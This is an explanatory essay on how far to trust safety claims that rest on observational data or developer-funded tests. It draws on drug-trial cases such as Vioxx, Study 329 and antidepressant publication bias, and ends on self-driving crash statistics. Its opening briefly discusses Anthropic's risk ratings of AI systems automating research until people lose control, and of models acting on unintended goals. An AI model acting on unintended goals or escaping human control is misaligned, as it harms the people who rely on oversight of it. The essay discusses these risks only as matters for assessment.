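# How far to trust safety claims that rest on observational data or on tests run or paid for by the developer

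## Safety claims and the evidence behind them

A safety claim states that a product or system causes no harm, or harm below a stated level, under stated conditions. Drug makers and car makers have made such claims for decades, and companies that build advanced AI now publish them too. For example, in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of one kind of catastrophe as "very low". In that scenario, an AI model would automate research and development in an important field and speed it up so much that the balance of power between nations shifts or people lose control of the technology.

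Anthropic based its judgment that the risk was "very low" on three kinds of evidence. It ran capability tests on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher, and none said yes. It also plotted how fast its models were improving, though it said it had low confidence in the result. All of this evidence came from the company that sells the model, and Anthropic did not put a number on the risk.

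METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the case in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. Its agreement relied on other evidence, some of which became available after the model's release. Such ratings can also change quickly. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of a related risk, that models would act on unintended goals in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

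In its May verdict, METR distinguishes whether a safety claim is true from whether the evidence offered for it gives good reason to believe it. Readers tend to confuse these two questions, and those outside the company can usually judge only the evidence.

### How the data arose and who produced them

Observational evidence is data on what happened when nobody assigned who was exposed. Examples include hospital records, crash statistics, diet surveys and logs of how people use a chatbot. In a randomised trial, by contrast, chance decides who or what gets the treatment.

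Researchers assign treatments at random to guard against confounding, a distortion that arises when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose surgeons choose their fitter patients for keyhole surgery and give the frail ones the traditional open operation. A smaller share of patients will die after keyhole surgery even if the technique is no safer, because fitter patients are more likely to survive either operation. Assigning the operations at random would put roughly equal shares of fit and frail patients in each group. It would also roughly balance differences that surgeons did not record, which careful record-keeping cannot do.

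Randomised trials also have weaknesses as evidence of safety. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, point out that new, rare or slow harms seldom show up in trial reports, and that many trials exclude the patients the treatment is most likely to hurt. Studying such harms may therefore require observational data, despite its biases.

Most laboratory tests of AI models are experiments in that the tester chooses the inputs, but they often lack a comparison group and don't use random assignment. Confounding is a minor worry in such tests. The bigger worry is that the developer may have chosen the test, run it and decided what counted as a pass.

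In medicine, sponsorship bias means a systematic tilt of results or conclusions towards the interest of whoever pays for or runs the study. It need not involve fraud, or even a conscious decision. For AI, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, distinguish first-party evaluation (by the developer), second-party evaluation (by a contractor of the developer) and third-party evaluation (by a body independent of it). They define independence as having no commercial or contractual entanglement with the developer. This standard is demanding because an evaluator who takes no fee may still have agreed to limits on what it can publish. They want the public to know about both the fee and the limits, because people may read a pre-release test as an assurance of safety.

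Developers' financial interests are only one reason for outside testing, and another applies even to an entirely honest developer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own systems, particularly once people use those systems in settings nobody anticipated during development.

### Why "no harm found" comes cheap

Research that is bad at detecting effects makes it harder to show that a product works but easier to claim that it is safe. Suppose a company wants to show that its drug lowers blood pressure. If the trial is too small or too short, or the nurses measure carelessly, random variation hides the effect and the company has nothing to advertise. If the company uses the same trial to look for liver damage, it will probably find none, even if the drug causes it, and that result will seem to support a claim of safety.

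Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators reported that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Altman and Bland also cite a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had failed to show a significant difference. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

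Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all, and then to look for the size of the association and the uncertainty around it. Loke and colleagues would also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. They are suspicious of phrases such as "the drugs were well tolerated", and if a study does not mention side effects, they think it is usually safest to assume that nobody checked for them or nobody recorded the results.

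The same gap exists for AI systems in use. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, and an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach. A system with no recorded incidents may still have many flaws that nobody has encountered yet, or that people found but did not know where to report. Many of the flaw researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to were unaware of the existing reporting channels.

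A clean record from a large and careful search is good evidence that the harm, if it exists, is rare, and we can calculate how rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a test runs *n* times, each run independent of the others, and the harm never occurs. If the true probability of harm in each run is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

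(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With *n* = 1,000, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true risk were higher than that, a clean run of 1,000 would happen less than one time in twenty.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged their fellow surgeons to use the rule of three. Keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming operations with zero deaths or even zero complications. The paper recommends the rule for *n* above 30. In smaller samples, the upper limit it gives is somewhat too high. For ten trials without an event, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

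If ten million people each face a risk once, a bound of 0.3% on that risk allows for up to 30,000 people harmed. A harm that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs also has a 37% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs, which is not feasible for catastrophes. A claim like Anthropic's therefore needs support other than a count of past disasters, and Anthropic's rests on what the model cannot yet do.

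The bound also makes it easy to overestimate risk, because 0.3% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, not an estimate of the actual rate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that were seen only after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect's official frequency higher than its actual one.

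The bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand prompts that reword the same twenty questions are closer to twenty runs than to a thousand, and the bound for twenty runs is about 14%. Good behavior on 1,000 polite requests also doesn't show how a model would respond to a determined attacker, because the bound applies only to the kind of request that was tested.

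### Random error and bias

The rule of three deals with random error, the luck of which cases fall into the sample. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times the data halves it. Altman and Bland give the example of the clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, that doctors gave after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had shown a statistically significant effect, and doctors were slow to appreciate the drug. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies of one question, then showed that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%. Most of the single trials had been too small to detect the effect reliably.

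Bias is error that consistently pushes in the same direction, and collecting more data does not reduce it. For example, Loke and colleagues report that active surveillance and checklists find substantially more side effects than passive methods do. If a drug makes 3% of patients ill and only a third of those mention it unprompted, a trial that waits for complaints will record about 1%. Increasing the trial from 300 patients to 30,000 shrinks the margin of error from about one percentage point to about a tenth of a point, but the recorded rate will still be about a third of the true one.

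The same reasoning applies to the rule of three. If a test catches only a fraction *s* of the harms that occur, the bound after *n* clean runs rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*s* × *n*). After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.6% if the test catches half of the harms and 3% if it catches a tenth. If a harm takes five years to appear and the study lasts one year, *s* is zero, and the study can't provide a bound however many participants it has.

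Confounding and sponsorship bias are both systematic errors. Data from millions of miles driven or hundreds of millions of conversations can nearly eliminate random error without reducing either bias. A large sample in a safety claim therefore deserves less weight than it usually gets, at least until someone has explained how the data were produced.

### Two ratios

The risk ratio is the risk of an outcome in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. If 2 in 1,000 patients die after keyhole surgery and 10 in 1,000 after open surgery, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the 22% reduction in the streptokinase trials corresponds to about 0.78. The ratio doesn't explain the difference, so a figure of 0.2 could come from a safer operation, fitter patients or both. It also doesn't show the absolute risk, and a doubled risk matters little if the original risk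 was one in ten million but a great deal if it was one in ten. When neither group has any events, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Loke and colleagues note that such studies cannot be included in a meta-analysis of risk ratios, which is a problem when the harm is rare.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Evidence with a ratio of 1 gives the reader no reason to become more or less confident in the claim, however impressive it looks.

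Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without causing a particular harm. This result is over 20,000 times more likely if the model never causes the harm than if it causes it in one run in a hundred. If the alternative is one run in a thousand, the ratio is only about 2.7. The same test can therefore rule out a frequent harm but provide only weak evidence against a rare one, so "the model passed" means little until someone has said which harm, and at what rate, the test was meant to exclude.

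A likelihood ratio also depends on the publisher's conduct. If a developer would have found some reassuring result to release whether or not its product was safe, the release has a ratio close to 1 and provides little evidence of safety, even if every figure in it is correct. To use such ratios to decide how much to discount a claim, readers also need to estimate how probable the claim was before they saw the evidence.

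### Two separate weaknesses

Observational data and a sponsor's influence weaken a claim in different ways, and either can occur without the other, so checking only the funding statement can lead a reader to trust the wrong study. A drug maker can pay for a randomised trial, keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug, and follow everybody for years. Such a trial may be sound even though the company badly wants a particular result. A university group with no industry funding can compare keyhole and open surgery from hospital records and publish a risk ratio of 0.2 that reflects only how surgeons chose patients for each operation.

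A safety claim can rest on observational data and also come from the developer. A company that searches its own usage logs for signs of harm and finds few has a stake in the result, and outsiders often cannot tell how thoroughly it searched. Having an independent analyst search the same logs would address the conflict of interest, but if careful customers adopted the product first, the analyst would reach the same misleadingly low figure. Conversely, randomisation does not stop a sponsor from choosing a weak comparison or leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished.

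## How a sponsor's influence enters a result, and how it is detected

A company that pays for a study can influence it at every stage, from deciding what to compare to deciding who is named as an author. Many of these decisions are defensible individually. The clearest evidence of how they work comes from drug research, because regulators keep files on unpublished trials and lawsuits have made internal company documents public.

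### Choosing the rival and its dose

In the 1990s and early 2000s, several companies sold newer drugs for schizophrenia and paid for randomised trials that compared one with another. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them funded by companies. They took 30 of the sponsored reports, masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts, and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsors to rate which drug did better. The doctors rated the sponsor's drug better in 27 of the 30. If each drug in a pair had an even chance of being rated better, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 tries.

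Lilly makes olanzapine and Janssen makes risperidone, and each firm's trials comparing the two drugs tended to favour its own. The two sets of trials can't both be right about which drug is better in general, though each trial may have been right about the doses it used. This conflict suggests that sponsors' high win rates don't only reflect companies backing good drugs.

Doses are probably part of the explanation. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that the best range for risperidone was 4–8 mg a day, with more movement disorders and no extra benefit above that, but several trials allowed 10 or 12 mg. Some of the manufacturer's trials used 2–6 mg, while its competitors' trials consistently used higher doses. Some trials also capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. The sponsor's product looks safer if the rival drug is given at too high a dose, and more effective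 if that dose is too low. Randomisation and blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug) don't prevent either distortion.

A sponsor can also pick a question whose answer it already knows. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial on weight gain that compares a drug with little effect on weight to one that doctors already know causes weight gain. Other trials were designed to show only that the sponsor's drug was no worse than its rival, and in a few of them a drug could meet that standard with just over 60% of the rival's effect.

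A reader can check the doses against treatment guidelines, as Heres and colleagues did, and against the doses that the rival drug's maker uses in its own trials. Heres and colleagues also suggest that sponsors ask the competitor to propose the dose for its own drug. They caution that only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could prove that the feature changed the result, and they think most of the flaws were subtle and not deliberate attempts to mislead.

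### Deciding what to count, and until when

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. The drug's main trial, VIGOR, randomly assigned about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The investigators mainly compared stomach and gut complications, but they also monitored heart attacks.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a risk ratio of 4.25. Three more, all on rofecoxib, were missing. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) recalculated the ratio with all 20 rofecoxib cases and got 5.0, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.

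According to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs in this class, told Pharm Exec that the trial's independent monitoring board had set the date. Fixing a cut-off in advance normally stops anyone from ending the count when the results look favourable. In VIGOR, though, the investigators kept counting gut complications for a month after they stopped counting heart attacks, so the extra month could add to the drug's apparent benefit but not to its apparent harm. The article did not mention this difference.

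The missing cases probably misled readers less than the wording did. Even without them, there were 17 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, a fourfold difference. The article presented this as a reduction in risk with naproxen rather than an increase with rofecoxib, and gave percentages without the number of heart attacks. To explain a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have to prevent four in five heart attacks, but observational studies later estimated that it reduces them by about 14%.

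The regulator's file was enough to show that the article had left out heart attacks. Merck said it had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about them in 2000, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*, and the FDA posted them online in February 2001. The journal's editors saw them that year but assumed the authors had learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005 a subpoenaed memo showed that at least two authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Curfman and colleagues also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data two days before Merck's researchers first submitted the article.

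James Wright, who had publicised the three cases in 2002, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted in 2001. At the time, he was an expert witness for five law firms in the Vioxx litigation. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of an excess of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

### Leaving trials unpublished

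Companies that apply to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support the application. They must say beforehand how they will collect and analyse the data, then report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data. The FDA's files therefore list these trials whether or not they were published.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the files and searched the journals for a published version of each. If they couldn't find one, they wrote to the manufacturer.

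| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the main outcome that the company had named in advance. Nine of these articles left that result out, and two placed it below a more favourable one.

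Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The average was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. In the FDA's data, the average for only the trials that journals published is 0.37. So roughly speaking, leaving out unpublished trials accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way articles reported the published trials accounts for the rest.

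The drugs still beat placebo on average. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies and their researchers had withheld manuscripts or journals had rejected them, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the sponsors. The comparison shows how much evidence can go missing from the journals, but it covers only benefits, so it doesn't measure how many side effects also went missing.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found that journals had reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones in line with the FDA's verdict. In the older set, journals had done so for 3 of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive.

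### What a funnel plot can find

Most fields have no regulator's file to compare with the journals, so analysts often look for missing studies with a funnel plot. They plot each study's result on the horizontal axis and its precision, which depends largely on its size, on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the average at the top and small ones scatter widely to both sides at the bottom, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If researchers or journals have held back small studies with unwelcome results, one of the bottom corners will be empty, and a statistical test can detect the asymmetry.

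A funnel plot works best when the missing studies are smaller than the published ones. In the antidepressant files they were about the same size, with a median of 146 patients in unpublished trials and 153 in published ones. When trials are missing because of their results rather than their size, the whole funnel can shift without leaving an obvious gap at the bottom. Turner and colleagues warn that no available test is known to detect selective reporting reliably, or to rule it out.

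A funnel plot can't detect a skewed design if all the studies share it. Suppose 20 trials compare two equally good drugs, and each gives the rival drug at a dose so poorly chosen that the sponsor's drug appears better by 0.2. Every point on the plot moves 0.2 to the right, so the funnel stays symmetrical but is centred on 0.2 instead of zero. Someone has to check the doses in the trial protocols to find the error.

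A funnel plot can also be asymmetrical when no studies are missing. For example, small trials may enrol sicker patients, who benefit more from treatment. Asymmetry is still a reason to look for missing studies, though even a symmetrical plot provides only weak reassurance that there are none.

### Redoing the analysis

Even in a published trial, someone decided how to classify each side effect, which patients to include and which measures to emphasise. Outsiders can check those decisions properly only by getting the data and redoing the analysis.

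In Study 329, the best-known case, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GlaxoSmithKline) tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. They took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. Keller and colleagues reported in 2001 that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the full dataset as part of an initiative to restore abandoned trials. They concluded that neither drug had shown efficacy and that both had increased harms. Gizmodo reported that the harms of paroxetine included a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and actions.

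Critics of the 2001 article say that it classified suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". If so, readers could not have learned from the article's tables what those patients had done, though the patients' individual records would show it.

Reanalysts make judgement calls too, and a team that takes on a notorious trial may expect to find something wrong with it. Their advantage is that others can repeat their work on the same data. When two analyses disagree, readers can trace the disagreement to particular choices, but when the sponsor's analysis is the only one, they often can't see that there was a choice.

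The journal did not attach an expression of concern to the article until September 2025, after a critic had sued its publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). GlaxoSmithKline had agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, which covered the reanalysis, noted that the FDA had first warned of the drug's risks in young people more than a decade before.

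### Writing a conclusion the results don't support

Some studies report their results accurately but overstate them in their conclusions. Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, examined this in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. The review pooled papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. In the six papers that checked whether conclusions matched results, they matched less often in industry-sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.98). At that ratio, if conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 studies without industry sponsorship, they would match in about 75 of 100 industry-sponsored studies.

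*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without industry funding reported larger benefits from statins than studies with it. The industry-funded studies nevertheless drew conclusions that favoured the statin more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). The numbers are small, and chance could just about explain the difference in conclusions.

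Selective emphasis in an abstract or conclusion is the easiest kind of influence to check, because the article contains everything a reader needs. But many readers, including doctors, only have time for the abstract. Heres and colleagues describe an abstract that reported in detail a significant difference in movement disorders in favour of the sponsor's drug, but mentioned side effects on which the drug did worse without saying whether those differences were significant. It helps to read the results before the conclusion, and to have someone rate the study without knowing who paid for it.

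### Hiding who wrote the paper

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The named authors, Williams, Kroes and Munro, worked at two universities and a consultancy, and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit brought to light an email from an employee of Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup. The employee suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper if its staff wrote the text and the outside experts "would just edit & sign their names", and added that the company had handled Williams, Kroes and Munro the same way.

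The journal retracted the review in late 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Other publications had cited it 614 times, and many kept citing it without criticism after 2017. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the retraction, said nobody had complained to him directly until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, wrote in July 2025. He retracted the review mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being credited as co-authors. He also objected that it based its conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. The retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) excerpts, adds that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto.

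Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that the paper's acknowledgements gave Monsanto's scientists appropriate credit. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues ask the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that nobody has shown fraud or a scientific flaw, that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed the limits on their access to proprietary data, and that regulators and expert panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Van den Berg has refused.

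Critics of the retraction are right that ghostwriting doesn't make a chemical dangerous. Whether glyphosate causes cancer remains in dispute. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. The EPA has said its new assessment will not rely on the retracted paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

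But a review article contains no new experiment. Most of its readers can't check all the underlying studies, so they rely on the authors' judgement about which ones matter. Three outside experts who agree with the manufacturer provide some evidence that it is right, which the manufacturer can't provide by agreeing with itself. The email therefore removes much of the evidence the paper seemed to add, even if every sentence in the paper is correct.

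Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating claims that two more papers supporting the safety of glyphosate, one from 2013 and one from 2015, were ghostwritten. Authors on both papers stand by their work. David Kirkland, a co-author of the 2013 paper, says it was not ghostwritten and that he thought it important to ignore any suggestions from glyphosate manufacturers. The 2015 paper listed a Monsanto employee among its authors.

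People on both sides of this argument have interests in it. Jason MacLean, who, with Kaurov and Oreskes, has asked for the two papers to be retracted, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. Helmut Greim, the lead author of the 2015 paper, signed the editorial with Borgert, as did the editor-in-chief of the journal that published both papers.

Hidden authorship is very hard to detect from a published text. In this case, the email came out only through a lawsuit, and another eight years passed before anyone brought it to the journal's editors.

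### Funding people who already agree

A company can bias a whole field without altering any study. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled how this can happen in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). The scientists in their model use different methods and all report honestly, but the company funds those whose methods already tend to favour its product. The funded scientists can run more studies, so they publish more. Because the field rewards productivity, they also gain more influence over how newcomers work, and their methods spread.

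A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the laboratories in a field use a method that favours the drug 80% of the time, and the other half use one that favours it 40% of the time. If they all publish equally, 60% of the literature is favourable. If a company then funds the first group so that each of its laboratories publishes three times as much, the favourable share rises to 70%. If the method's success then leads other laboratories to adopt it, until three-quarters of laboratories use it and publish at the higher rate, the share reaches 76%.

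Holman and Bruner had in mind a real case in which doctors for years gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the theory that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. Researchers who accepted that theory could honestly report that the drugs worked. A large trial that counted deaths then found that some of these drugs killed patients.

Comparing results from different methods, such as studies of heartbeats and studies of deaths, can expose industrial selection. Comparing a scientist's results before and after the grant won't reveal it, because the results don't change. Disclosing the grant doesn't help much either. Comparing funded scientists with unfunded ones can also miss it. Once scientists without company money have adopted the favoured method, their results look like those of the funded scientists, and the sponsor's influence seems smaller than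 it is.

### The size of the difference

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the Cochrane review covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. In its risk ratios, industry sponsorship is the exposure, so a ratio above 1 means that a feature is more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
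|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 60 of 100 studies without industry money reported favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 means about 76 of 100 industry-funded studies would. This difference is substantial, but far too small to make industry results worthless.

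The result on harms matters most for safety claims, and it is the least certain. Cochrane describes the harms results of industry and other studies as "similar" and rates the evidence as very low quality. But the estimate, 1.37, is higher than the one for efficacy, and its interval runs from industry studies reporting favourable harms results about a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often. Calling this "similar" comes close to treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none, a mistake Altman and Bland warned against. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier edition of the review as showing that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to find harms, but the 2017 figures don't establish that either.

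The best-measured sponsorship bias in medicine concerns whether products work, so we can't assume that the 1.27 figure also holds for claims that they are safe. The bias could well be larger for safety, because a weak study is less likely to detect harm, which helps a sponsor that hopes to find none. VIGOR and Study 329 show that published trials can leave out harms, but a few notorious cases don't show how often this happens.

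*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer figures from a narrower sample, which includes 409 heavily cited trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which compares the odds of a favourable result in the two groups and exaggerates the difference when both percentages are high. The risk ratio, which compares the percentages directly, is about 1.15. The comparison also includes no trials free of industry money, so it can't replace the Cochrane estimate.

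### Why the usual quality checks miss it

Reviewers of medical trials rate each one on a standard list of possible biases, including whether the investigators randomised properly, whether they lost track of patients, and whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who got the drug (blinding). A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that industry studies did better than other studies on blinding and no differently on most of the other items. It concluded that the standard ratings cannot explain why industry studies report more favourable results.

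Quality ratings can miss a sponsor's influence. A trial can pass every item on the quality checklist and still give the rival drug at a poor dose. Trials that were never published can't be rated. The ratings concern how a trial was run, so a sponsor's trial can get full marks even if its written conclusion goes beyond the data.

The same thing seems to happen with review articles. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without an industry sponsor. Yet a high risk of bias was about equally common in both groups. The risk ratio of 17 (interval 2.3 to 127) is very rough because there were only four industry reviews.

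Lisa Bero, senior author of the Cochrane review, told the University of Sydney that "we have no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". Critics of industry can overstate their findings too. In the same announcement, Bero called the review "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results and conclusions, although the review rates its evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions.

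### Innocent explanations

Late-stage trials are expensive, so a company will usually pay for one only if earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed. Academics may be more willing to test a drug that seems unlikely to work. This difference would give industry trials more favourable efficacy results even if every company behaved perfectly, and it probably explains some of the 1.27.

The quality of a drug doesn't explain the antipsychotic trials, where the winner between the same two drugs changed with the sponsor. It also doesn't explain why the same antidepressant trial could be negative in the FDA's file and positive in a journal, and it has no bearing on whether an article's conclusion fits its results.

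Another explanation is that industry trials are often better. Heres and colleagues praise their randomisation, data management and auditing, and note that independent trials are often too small to find a significant difference. The nine independent trials in their collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group. A larger trial is more likely to detect a real benefit, so size may explain why industry trials report favourable efficacy results more often. But a larger trial should also detect more side effects, so size does not explain a cleaner safety record.

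Better blinding, which people sometimes cite in defence of industry trials, makes their more favourable results harder to explain. Patients and doctors who know who received the new drug tend to report more benefit from it. If industry trials are better blinded, that alone should make their results slightly less favourable than those of other trials.

### Comparing funders within one meta-analysis

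To check whether industry trials get better results because companies test more promising products, analysts can compare trials of the same product. They collect every trial of one drug for one condition, group the trials by funder, and compare the groups' pooled averages. If the industry trials show a larger benefit or fewer harms, the drug's quality can't be the reason, since both groups tested the same drug.

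Comparisons between industry-funded trials and other trials are observational, because nobody assigns funders to trials at random. Industry trials may use higher doses, healthier patients or a weaker comparator, and these differences can confound the result. Analysts can limit the comparison to trials with similar doses and patients, but the choice of dose may be how the sponsor influenced the result. If so, an estimate adjusted for dose leaves out part of the bias they are trying to measure.

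Comparing industry trials with other trials requires a lot of trials. Suppose the pooled benefit is 0.41 in the industry trials and 0.31 in the others, with standard errors (a measure of random error) of 0.05 and 0.07. The difference is 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.07²), or about 0.09, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.27. This difference is as large as the one Turner and colleagues found between the journals and the FDA's files, but here it could not be distinguished from chance. The interval would usually be even wider for rare harms, because most trials record only a few events or none.

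The statin researchers made this kind of comparison using 49 animal studies with 954 animals in total. Statins reduced hardening of the arteries overall, but the benefit was greater in the studies without industry money, the opposite of the pattern expected from sponsorship bias. Academics also have reasons to want striking results, which are easier to publish, and a company deciding whether to fund human trials may want accurate results from its animal studies.

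## How observational data can make something look safer than it is

Crash statistics for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves are observational, like the comparisons between funders. A company counts crashes and miles with its system on and publishes a rate. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they tend to do so on easy roads.

Most of the disputed figures come from Tesla. Its Autopilot system combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time. Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so its figures avoid some of the problems with Tesla's.

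### A useless system that looks 58% safer

Suppose a driving system has no effect on safety. With or without it, cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2.0 in cities. Drivers use the system mainly on motorways.

| | Motorway miles | Motorway crashes | City miles | City crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 45 | 10 million | 20 | 0.65 |
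| System off | 30 million | 15 | 70 million | 140 | 1.55 |

The overall crash rate is 58% lower with the system on, even though the system prevented no crashes. Road type is a confounder because it affects both whether drivers use the system and how often they crash.

We can remove the distortion by calculating each group's rate as if both drove the same mix of roads. With half the miles on motorways and half in cities, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.25 for both groups. Any other shared mix also gives equal rates.

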